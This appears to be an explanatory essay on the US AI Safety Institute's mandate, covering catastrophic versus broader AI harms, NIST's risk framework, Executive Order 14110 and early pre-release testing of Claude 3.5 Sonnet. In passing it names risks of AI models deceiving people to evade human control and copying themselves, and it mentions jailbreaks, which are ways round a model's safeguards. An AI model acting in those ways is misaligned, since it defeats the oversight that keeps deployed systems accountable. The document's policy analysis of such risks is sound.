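# Catastrophic Risk and Broad Trustworthy AI in the Mission of the US AI Safety Institute

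## Background: NIST, the institute and two kinds of AI risk

The US AI Safety Institute was an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 to work out how to test advanced AI systems for safety. The Trump administration, which thought its agenda was too broad, renamed it in June 2025.

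People meant different things by the "safety" in the institute's name. Some meant catastrophic risk, the danger of harm on a very large scale, such as AI helping with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, or people losing control of AI systems. Others also meant the wider harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfair treatment, loss of privacy, and false or abusive content. NIST had worked on those wider harms for years before anyone proposed an institute. Much of the later argument was about whether one small office should take on both kinds of risk.

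NIST is a measurement agency. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their own equipment, and writes technical guidelines. It is not a regulator, so it cannot ban a product or fine its maker. Its overview of its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), covers research, testing, guidelines and standards, but no rules or penalties. (The title is newer than the page because the Trump administration made "super intelligence", or SI, the federal government's term for AI in September 2026.) A NIST method matters when others choose to adopt it, or when an authority with legal power writes it into a rule.

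### Two tests

One danger is that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. To assess it, evaluators measure "uplift", which is how much further a person gets with the model than the same person would without it. One way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, as in medicine. Suppose 100 volunteers with no biology training attempt harmless planning tasks that resemble steps towards a weapon. Half of them, picked at random, may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. If 12 of the 50 with the model succeed, against 8 of the 50 without it, the uplift is 24% minus 16%, or 8 percentage points.

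A tester of software that screens job applications wants to know whether it treats groups of people differently. Suppose it passes 24% of 2,000 men and 16% of 2,000 women on to an interview. The gap is again 8 points, and the tester then has to find out whether anything relevant to the work explains it.

These invented numbers are identical in both cases to show how much the amount of data matters. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far chance alone tends to push it) is about 8 points, so the weapon study cannot distinguish a real uplift of 8 points from none. With 2,000 in each group, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the same gap is more than six times as large. The screening software produces a data point with every job application, while researchers running the uplift study have to recruit and supervise every participant. Even a large uplift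 trial would only show how people did on stand-in tasks, because testing them on the real task would be unethical.

For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of such uplift studies and found methodological problems at every stage of a study. Some remedies are emerging, such as shared libraries of standard tasks. Official guidance has been slow to arrive. NIST opened its first public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November 2026, three years after the institute's founding. Methods for simpler tests, which put a fixed set of questions to a model, are also unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

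The two tests also call for different experts. The weapons test needs people who can judge which laboratory steps are the real obstacles to making a weapon, and much of that knowledge is secret and held outside NIST. When President Biden assigned federal AI work in October 2023, he told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make such weapons. The hiring test needs statisticians, people who know employment law and people who know the job. NIST already had experience in this area, having published a study of bias in AI.

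Victims of an attack and rejected applicants may never have used the AI system themselves. But an applicant is a particular person who can complain, and the employer can reconsider. The victims of a biological attack could be anyone, in very large numbers, and nobody can reverse the harm. This harm has also not happened yet, whereas unfair screening can be going on today.

Testing a hiring system is not necessarily easier than testing whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Everybody agrees that giving such help is bad and the difficulty is observing whether a model does it, whereas hiring outcomes can be counted but people disagree about what they should be. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) points out that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and uses, and that a system can make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still shut out people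 with disabilities. NIST also sorts bias into three sources, all of which can operate without any intent to discriminate: the institutions and society around a system, its data and algorithms, and the people who read its output. Comparing pass rates will mostly catch the effect of bias and will not show which source produced it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Before the institute existed, NIST had already tried to cover all of this in one framework. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. It is a voluntary guide for organizations in any industry that build or use AI. It has four functions: "govern" (settling who in the organization is responsible for what), "map" (working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there), "measure"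 (assessing and tracking those risks) and "manage" (ranking the risks and acting on them).

The goal of all this is "trustworthy AI", which NIST breaks down into seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its makers intend and keeps doing it.
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully.
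- Accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not work to the unjust disadvantage of particular people or groups.

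NIST presents the first of these as the base for the others, with accountability and transparency running alongside all of them. It acknowledges that these characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. The framework helps an organization notice such a trade-off but does not resolve it, because the answer depends on the values of the organization and the people affected.

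Catastrophic harm is not one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A model that helps with a weapon fails under "safe", since it endangers life, and partly under "secure and resilient", where NIST includes abuse and misuse by hostile users. The fit is awkward because validity is the foundation of NIST's scheme, and more of it makes most systems better. Screening software that predicts job performance more accurately is, other things equal, less likely to turn people away for bad reasons. But if a model answers questions about pathogens, accuracy makes it more dangerous when hostile users have access to it. Such a model could be reliable, well documented and fair to its users, and none of this would protect anybody from an attack.

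The framework mentions catastrophe in its advice on setting priorities, where NIST is at its strictest. Where severe harms are already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", it advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". In principle, this ranks catastrophic risk above nearly everything else in the document. But NIST declines to prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so each organization decides for itself when the condition applies, and nobody checks its decision.

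NIST's definition of risk has the same problem. The framework defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. That covers both agendas, because a rare disaster and a common injustice can each be a large risk. But both quantities have to be estimated. An employer's records give a decent estimate of both for a hiring system, while an uplift trial gives only a rough idea of how one ingredient of the probability of a biological attack might change. It leaves out how many people want to attempt an attack and what would stop them. NIST acknowledged that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and a body that set out to fill that gap could reasonably have started with either agenda.

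### What Biden's order asked of NIST and Commerce

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and gives instructions to most of the federal government. Many of the technical instructions are for the Secretary of Commerce, often "acting through" the director of NIST.

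One definition does a great deal of work in the order. A "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model that

- has learned from broad data, generally without human labelling of the examples;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it);
- is useful across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

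Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful automated cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, so the definition depends on what the model could do without them.

Sorting the main tasks by the kind of risk they address takes some judgement, but most fall clearly on one side.

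| Agenda | Task | Assigned to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity | NIST | 270 days |
| Severe risk | Guidelines for red-teaming (adversarial testing), especially of dual-use foundation models | NIST | 270 days |
| Severe risk | Compulsory reports from developers of dual-use foundation models and owners of very large computing clusters | Commerce | 90 days |
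| Severe risk | Work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST | 180 days to begin |
| Wider harms | A generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 270 days |
| Wider harms | A report, then guidance, on labelling, detecting and authenticating synthetic content | Commerce | 240 days, then 180 more |
| Wider harms | Guidelines for judging differential privacy, a technique for sharing facts about a group while protecting its members | NIST | 365 days |
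| Wider harms | Tools to help agencies manage AI that affects people's rights or safety | NIST | 90 days after White House guidance |
| Both | Secure software practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | NIST | 270 days |
| Both | Testing environments for trustworthy AI and privacy technology | NIST | 270 days |
| Both | A plan for promoting AI standards abroad | Commerce | 270 days |

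The two agendas have the same number of tasks, but the tasks differ in kind. Most of the work on wider harms was to produce documents that agencies or companies could consult, which NIST had long experience of doing. On severe risk, Biden asked NIST for ways to test capabilities that nobody yet had settled methods for measuring. The only legal compulsion in the table also concerned severe risk. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, Commerce was to make companies report on their training of dual-use foundation models, how they protected the models, and the results of red-team tests.

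NIST had a part in that compulsion without becoming a regulator. Its red-teaming guidance would remain advisory, but companies would have to report to the government how their models performed in tests based on it. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to hand over any test results they already had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself.

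It was hard to decide which models the reporting duty should cover, because the government cared about what a model enables people to do and could not yet measure that. The order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, since it is easy to count. Until Commerce defined better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

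Some tasks fit both agendas. Red-teaming is on the severe side of the table because Biden asked for it "especially" for dual-use foundation models. But the order's list of flaws a red team might look for includes both "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and misuse of the system, so a tester who followed it strictly would check a powerful model for prejudice as well as for help with weapons. The generative AI companion could also have covered weapons, and NIST had to decide how far it should while writing it. NIST published the document in July 2024 as the Generative AI Profile.

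The order does not mention the institute. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*, a news report from May 2024, describes the institute as created to support the mandates that the order gave Commerce. That description covers both the privacy guidelines and the weapons tests. NIST and Commerce still had to decide which tasks the institute would do and which would stay with the rest of NIST, and the institute gave part of the answer in its strategic vision of May 2024.

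### Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. She joined the British government's summit on AI safety the next day. The White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains the administration's most direct argument for joining the two agendas.

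She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which she said could endanger millions of lives. People often call such dangers existential because they threaten humanity's survival, she said, and she called them profound and in need of global action. She then asked whether other harms were not also existential for the person or family affected: a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked the same about disinformation and democracy. To define AI safety, she concluded, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

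In a background note for reporters, archived by the American Presidency Project (2023), a White House official described the same range as running "from potentially catastrophic risks to societal harms that are already happening". The breadth was evidently deliberate.

Harris's argument makes it hard to treat present harms as minor just because they happen to one person at a time, and hard for a government to excuse itself from dealing with them by pointing to something bigger. But it relies on changing the meaning of "existential" from the end of humanity to the ruin of one life. Someone who thinks scale matters enormously can accept every one of Harris's examples and still want most of the money and scarce experts to go to preventing a pandemic. The government's duty to deal with all these harms also doesn't mean that a single office should do so. A regulator, a court or a civil rights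 agency might do far more for the man in prison than a laboratory of AI testers could.

Harris described the institute itself much more narrowly than she had defined safety. She said it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". The institute's supporters could take this to describe a testing laboratory or, using the definition she had just given, a body whose mandate also covered bias and deepfakes.

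### The names

- 1 November 2023: Harris announces the United States AI Safety Institute, which NIST houses.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*; the institute keeps its name.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.
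- 29 September 2026: Trump orders the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still within NIST.

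## The May 2024 strategic vision and its three goals

On 21 May 2024, as an international summit on AI safety opened in Seoul, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a "strategic vision" for the institute, the first full account of its job. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had taken up the post in February after helping to draft Biden's executive order at the White House.

Nextgov's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) reports that in March Kelly described three pillars of the institute's work: testing and evaluation, safety and security protocols, and guidance on AI-generated content. The third deals with one particular source of harm. The goals that replaced the pillars in May were advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting institutions and coordination. All three are kinds of activity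 that the institute could pursue for any harm. This was a sensible way to organize an office whose subject was changing quickly, but it also meant that the institute did not have to specify which harms it would address first.

### Two principles and a chain

The vision starts from two principles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release of the same day, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, summarizes them as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science".

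Kelly summarized the argument for the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety in a 31 July 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank: "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, compared AI to electric cars, saying that far fewer people would buy a car with a one-in-ten chance of bursting into flames.

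The car buyer in this example is also the person who would be hurt, but with AI these are often different people. When an employer buys unfair screening software, job applicants lose the interviews. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has little personal reason to distrust it just because it might help a stranger make a pathogen. In cases like these, the need for customers' trust gives a developer only a weak incentive to be safe.

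Institute officials argued that severe harms would impede innovation because a disaster would turn people against the technology. Kelly said at CSIS that something going wrong could be "one of the biggest blockers to innovation". Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, said in the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025) that safety institutes had concentrated on national security and public safety risks because extreme versions of them would hold innovation back.

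Knight in effect used the chain to set priorities, so that work would start with the problems most likely to stop people adopting AI. The institute did not use it that way in the vision, and I think it would have been a poor rule, because it would have given little weight to harms to people with no say over adoption, however many people were affected.

The chain also doesn't address a developer whose finished model has just failed a test. Safety and innovation may well go together over a decade and still conflict in that week. In TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), an interviewer asked Kelly whether she saw the two as in tension. She answered "I really don't" and repeated the chain. The institute had no power to delay a release, so it never had to resolve such a conflict.

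The principle that AI safety depends on science is easier to defend. An agency that recommends a safeguard without knowing whether it works may do nothing for safety, and may make people overconfident. *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (Insurance Journal, 2024) quotes Kelly as saying in December 2024 that it was hard for policymakers to recommend best practices "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". She was talking about security, where people could easily find "jailbreaks", ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

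But science helps more with some harms than with others. It can measure a gap in hiring rates but cannot settle what fair rates would be, whereas there is little dispute about the aim of a weapons test. An institute that based its work on science was likely to prefer working on weapons risks, even though NIST had much more experience measuring bias.

### Five obstacles

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, summarized the vision on the day it appeared. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists five problems that the institute set out to tackle:

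- People have no commonly accepted definitions for AI safety.
- Methods of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV, NIST's collective name for checking that a system does what it should) are underdeveloped, so nobody can assess risk as a whole.
- No risk mitigations have a scientific basis across the whole life of a system, from design to deployment.
- Researchers do not understand well enough how a model's architecture and design shape its behavior.
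- Companies, civil society and governments coordinate on safety only to a limited extent and case by case.

Every item on this list applies to both agendas. Poor testing methods hinder someone checking a chatbot for prejudice as much as someone checking it for help with pathogens, and poor understanding of how design leads to behavior makes both problems harder to fix. Kelly told CSIS that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain outputs, and that new capabilities kept surprising them. These shared gaps in knowledge are probably the best argument for having one institute deal with both kinds of risk.

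The strategic vision lists the lack of a definition of AI safety as an obstacle, leaving the institute to define the scope of its own subject later. When TIME asked Kelly in September what the term meant to her, she said the institute took "a really broad view of AI safety" and gave examples.

Four of the five obstacles are gaps in knowledge or agreement about AI, and the fifth is poor coordination. An agency that measures things naturally notices what has not yet been measured, and its list leaves out other kinds of obstacles. For example, a regulator may lack the authority or staff to act on a harm that researchers already understand, which is the usual complaint about unfair automated decisions.

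### The three goals and how they connect

Under Goal 1, advancing the science, the institute planned to conduct and coordinate technical research and to test advanced models and systems, including before their developers released them. It described a mature science as one that would evaluate "both the systems and their broader impacts", so it meant to assess more than a model's raw abilities.

Kelly told CSIS that the institute would look at any model that showed a substantial increase in capabilities, because smaller and more efficient models were doing increasingly well on benchmarks of scientific knowledge. It did not want to limit itself to models above the executive order's computing threshold, whose developers reported to a different part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security. An increase in capabilities is a better criterion than computing power, but it is harder to apply,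 because someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies.

Goal 2 is to "articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate the practices of AI safety", which means writing guidelines on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and getting people to use them. The institute's first big product was a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in late July 2024 with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly said the draft was for developers but that buyers could use it too. Allen gave the example of a bank's chief technology officer who reads the guidance and then asks Google or Microsoft whether they follow it. Voluntary guidance can have some force this way, but only over risks that a bank cares about.

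Goal 3, supporting institutions and coordination, included international work. On the day the vision came out, Raimondo announced a plan for an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government offices, building on existing work with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union. The institute would bring them together near San Francisco later that year. Allen explained at CSIS why such a network might be useful even to countries that disagree. If the European Union demanded a safety score of 10 and the United States accepted a 5, a company would need only one set of tests as long as both measured the score the same way. Otherwise, it would need two sets of tests and two sets of specialists.

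The institute's domestic consortium then had about 280 members from AI companies, universities, civil society, and industries such as health care and finance. Kelly said it had just started task forces on biosecurity, safeguards, and getting organizations to adopt the AI Risk Management Framework and its new companion for generative AI. Biosecurity belongs to the agenda on severe risks and the framework mostly to the wider agenda, so the institute's coordination work covered both.

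Kelly called the relationship between research, testing and guidance a "virtuous cycle". Research suggests what to test for, and tests show what models do and which safeguards work. Guidance shares those results with developers and outside evaluators, who find new problems for researchers to study. Goal 3 adds results from other countries. Singapore was working on detecting and authenticating synthetic content, and Canada on risk mitigation. Britain had built suites of evaluations and made many of them freely available.

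Allen was puzzled that one government body would do all this, because he associated basic research with the National Science Foundation and testing with agencies like the highway safety administration. Kelly answered that NIST had combined research and testing for more than a century, and that its earlier AI research had contributed to the AI Risk Management Framework. She also said the institute would keep revising its guidance, whereas government agencies typically publish a document and move on.

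In practice the institute started in the middle of the cycle, with guidance rather than testing. The executive order required guidance within 270 days, and the institute met the deadline, but at the end of July Kelly was still looking forward to testing unreleased models "in the months ahead". The misuse draft therefore drew on what companies, academics and other institutes already knew, and not on the institute's own tests of new models. Kelly's remark in December about not knowing which safeguards work suggests that Goal 2 still depended on unfinished work under Goal 1. This was hardly the institute's fault, since it had to issue guidance by a fixed deadline whether or not the science was ready.

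### Where the wording leans

The institute's mission statement lists risks to individual rights, national security and public safety side by side. ANSI's summary uses the phrase "across the spectrum of risks", which recalls Vice President Harris's "full spectrum" in London. The wider harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, fall under individual rights. Read on its own, the mission statement suggests that the institute was giving the two agendas equal standing.

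The details of the goals treat the three groups less evenly. Under Goal 1, the institute again named all three when it described testing before deployment, but every example it gave was severe: chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and risks to human oversight or control of AI. It gave no example of testing an unreleased model for threats to individual rights. Goal 1 also mentions existing harms, on which the institute planned to work with the NIST laboratories. Under Goal 2, it named public safety and national security but not individual rights.

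The vocabulary is also cautious. The body of the text contains neither "bias" nor "catastrophic", the words each side of the argument would have looked for first. "Fair" and "privacy-enhanced", two of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, appear only in the closing description of NIST. The document therefore associates fairness and privacy more with NIST than with the new institute.

Word counts in a short policy document are weak evidence, and some of the pattern may be accidental. Examples that follow a general phrase do not limit its meaning. Readers in 2024 had also heard a lot about biased algorithms, while "risks to human oversight" needed explaining. And the three groups overlap. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, mentions in its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) self-driving cars that fail to recognize people with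 darker skin as pedestrians, which is a problem of both public safety and discrimination.

Still, the wording moves towards severe harm whenever it becomes more specific. I think the most informative detail is the plan to work with NIST's laboratories on existing harms. The laboratories already had the people and methods for that work, so sharing it with them was reasonable, and it left the institute freer to concentrate on what nobody else at NIST was doing. Someone worried about bias could be pleased that experienced people would handle it or annoyed that the new office would not lead the work, and the vision does not specify who would.

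The department avoided the problem in its press release by being even more general. It said the institute would test models for "potential and emerging risks" and mentioned neither weapons nor discrimination.

### Kelly on the institute's scope

Kelly publicly explained the scope several times in the following months. At CSIS, Allen asked whether the institute was focused on the most advanced AI rather than older technology such as image recognition. Kelly agreed, saying that the executive order had dealt separately with the uses of AI and that existing regulators had authority over AI in lending or employment decisions. She said the institute was focusing on "the underlying frontier models that are powering all this innovation".

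Twelve days later, on 12 August, she sounded quite different at an event at Johns Hopkins University's center in Washington. She said the institute was "taking a broad view of safety" and was "very much focused on the here and now risks" (Washington AI Network, *Interview Transcript*, 2024). She listed privacy, bias, discrimination, synthetic content and sexual abuse imagery, then the emerging risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September she told TIME much the same, citing privacy and synthetic content as present harms.

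These statements are compatible if the institute's scope depended on the type of AI rather than the type of harm, which I think is what Kelly meant. The institute would then be responsible for a frontier model that leaked private information, repeated prejudices, generated abusive images or helped with weapons, but not for a bank's lending software, however unfair it was.

It does leave out much of what Harris had talked about in London. Two of her three examples of harms that are existential for one person, the faulty healthcare algorithm and the biased facial recognition, involve specialized products already in use. By Kelly's account at CSIS, other agencies would have to deal with those. Only the deepfakes clearly involve the kind of general model the institute wanted to study.

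Kelly used that example too, telling the August audience that the misuse draft also dealt with "the things that are existential for people on a daily basis" and singling out child sexual abuse material and non-consensual imagery. The institute's first guidance on misuse was therefore broader than the wording of Goal 2, which leaves out individual rights.

The idea of misuse made this easy because it covers anyone who uses a model to do harm, whether they want a pathogen or a fake nude photograph. A developer can deal with both by looking for dangerous requests, restricting access and watching for abuse. But bias usually does not come from misuse. An employer may use screening software as its maker intended and still reject people unfairly, and advice on preventing deliberate misuse will not help those people.

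In August, the host separately asked how the institute was making sure that AI did not violate human rights. Kelly cited the civil society groups and labor unions in the consortium, regular outreach, and the institute's head of international engagement, Mark Latonero, whose career had centered on human rights. She did not mention any tests. Consultation can change which tests an agency runs, but it is a less definite commitment than the one the institute had made on weapons.

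In 2025 Knight likewise said that the institute's early mandate had a "real focus on national security and public safety risks", which meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that could help develop other AI in harmful ways. She had joined early and knew the work firsthand, but she was speaking after Trump had returned to office, when former officials had some reason to stress security.

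### A synthesis or a postponement

The vision can be read as a synthesis of the two agendas. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, offers the simplest theory for this reading. It defends the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On this definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with work on catastrophe, so a mission that covers both rights and national security needs no special explanation. However, the definition does not tell an office in the field what to work on, just as knowing that medicine includes both dermatology and epidemic control does not tell a small hospital which doctor to hire next.

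Two months before the vision came out, 21 organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Data & Society and the American Civil Liberties Union, made a more practical argument in CDT's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024). They argued that methods for dealing with today's harms are "evergreen". Testing before deployment, explaining outputs, assessing impact, measuring continuously and remedying harm would, they said, also help with new threats such as AI hijacking critical infrastructure. An agency that practised on current problems would be building the skills it needed for future ones.

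I find this about half convincing. Habits of documentation and testing carry over, and an agency that had never followed a harm from complaint to remedy would be a strange choice to manage a novel one. But continuous measurement and remedies are not much use against a biological attack, which has to be prevented the first time. The signatories accepted that novel risks deserved "some attention", but they were concerned that it should not come at the expense of existing harms.

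NAIAC took a similar position in the same month as the vision. Its members, who included a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive director of Data & Society, agreed that the institute should approach safety as "an expansive field" that runs from discrimination to weapons capable of mass casualties. They warned against "over-indexing on any one dimension of risk at the expense of others" and wanted the institute to cover harms from "relatively low-capability automated decision systems". Kelly put such systems outside the institute's scope when she spoke at CSIS two months later.

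This disagreement is partly about how much safety depends on the model and how much on its use. NAIAC held that safety depends on the setting in which people use a system, and reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered only what the system could do, not how people interacted with it or its effect on society. If NAIAC is right, testing frontier models by themselves will miss a lot. The argument for starting with the model is that many products are built on the same few models, so a flaw found in one model need not be found again in every product. This argument is strong for weapons, where much of the danger comes from the information the model can provide, and weaker for hiring, where much of it comes from what the employer does with the output.

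The strategic vision does not rank the three groups of risk, assign them shares of the budget, or give a rule for choosing between two projects when the staff can manage only one. NAIAC did not say what should come first either. This lack of priorities is the main evidence for seeing the vision as a compromise that postponed a decision. Raimondo could release it without disappointing either people worried about bioweapons or people worried about bias, because both groups could find their concerns in the mission statement.

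It was already reasonable to ask how the institute would rank its priorities, because the 21 organizations had told Raimondo that budget cuts at NIST might force "hard choices" about the most immediate ones. But the institute was only a few months old and Congress controlled its money, so a detailed ranking might have been out of date within a year. Many strategic plans are just as vague.

Kelly came closest to stating a priority when she talked about money. In August she said that the president had asked Congress for far more than the institute received, and that with such resources it could address a broader range of harms. She did not say which harms would have to wait for a larger budget, but the plans she listed at CSIS for the institute's next year did not include bias or privacy. They were to test frontier models, finish the misuse guidance, publish guidance on synthetic content and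 launch the international network.

She also had a good argument for such an order, although it does not appear in the vision. At CSIS she said that protecting national security and public safety was "a pretty core government function", and that the institute could draw on cyber expertise from the defense and intelligence agencies and on biological expertise from the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Universities and advocacy groups can audit a hiring tool, but they cannot easily get classified information about weapons. The institute could have chosen to start with the work that nobody outside government could do, without having to call discrimination unimportant.

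Outside observers mostly treated the institute as if it had made this choice. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped it with the British and Japanese institutes as specialized bodies without "catch-all" responsibilities for AI. They argued that sector-specific agencies would handle most effects of AI better, but that the most advanced models were changing fast enough to justify a dedicated body. They also reported criticism that such institutes could neglect fairness and bias, or innovation and national competitiveness.

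The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a meeting on 13 September between the AI Safety Institute's leaders and participants from universities, research organizations and advocacy groups. The participants were unsure what the institute had chosen to prioritize. They accepted that security risks could have far-reaching consequences, but wanted its work to include harms from current uses, such as failures of AI in water systems and bias in language models. They also asked the institute to clarify quickly how it would carry out the mission in its strategic vision, published almost four months earlier.

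## Testing frontier models for severe harm

Two weeks before the September listening session, where participants asked about its priorities, the institute had arranged to test unreleased models. It published results from two such tests in late 2024. In each case, a developer volunteered access to a new model. Staff tested it in a few fields for a limited period, compared it with models already on sale, and told the developer their findings before the release. Some weeks later, the institute published a summary and a long technical report.

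### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

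Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could therefore withhold a model, or hand it over too late for useful testing, without legal penalty. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order did not close this gap, because it required developers to report the results of their own tests but not to let the government run any.

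The companies had some reasons to cooperate anyway. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) mentions that both faced regulatory scrutiny and that California legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill. Cooperating with a federal laboratory could help a company argue that it was already behaving responsibly, though outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. The institute needed the companies' goodwill to get access to future models, which gave it a reason to be tactful when assessing current ones.

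NIST promised evaluations "across a range of risk areas" without listing them, so the agreements left room for work on both catastrophic risk and broad trustworthy AI. The institute's choice of tests showed what it would concentrate on.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published their results on 19 November. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they discussed methods and results with each other.

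They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model is no better at worrying tasks than one the public has used for months without disaster, releasing it probably adds little danger. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works less well for a long series, because many small improvements could add up to a model far more dangerous than the first.

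Most of the tests used the model as an "agent", able to take a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program gave the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a command. The program ran the command on an isolated system, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next command, until the model finished or ran out of turns. Staff first tried this on practice tasks, read the logs and repaired faults in the prompts and tools, because a broken tool can make a capable model look harmless.

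**Biology.** The American institute used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of practical research skills. The 1,166 questions covered tasks such as reading tables in scientific papers, correcting laboratory procedures and interpreting DNA sequences. PhD-level experts had answered the same questions, so the institute could compare Claude's results with theirs. Claude roughly matched the experts on tables and fell well short of them on three other sets. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could write and run code with standard biology software. Earlier evaluations had often tested models without such tools, so they may have underestimated what a user could do with the models.

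None of these questions was about weapons. The institute wrote that it had looked only at practical research and not at "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". It also pointed out that uplift studies in a real laboratory would be better evidence than a multiple-choice test. The British institute did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders could see only how Claude did on a proxy for the danger that officials mentioned most.

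The US AI Safety Institute tested Claude's cyber skills on 40 public challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find hidden text. Claude had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough, since a real attacker can also keep trying. It solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

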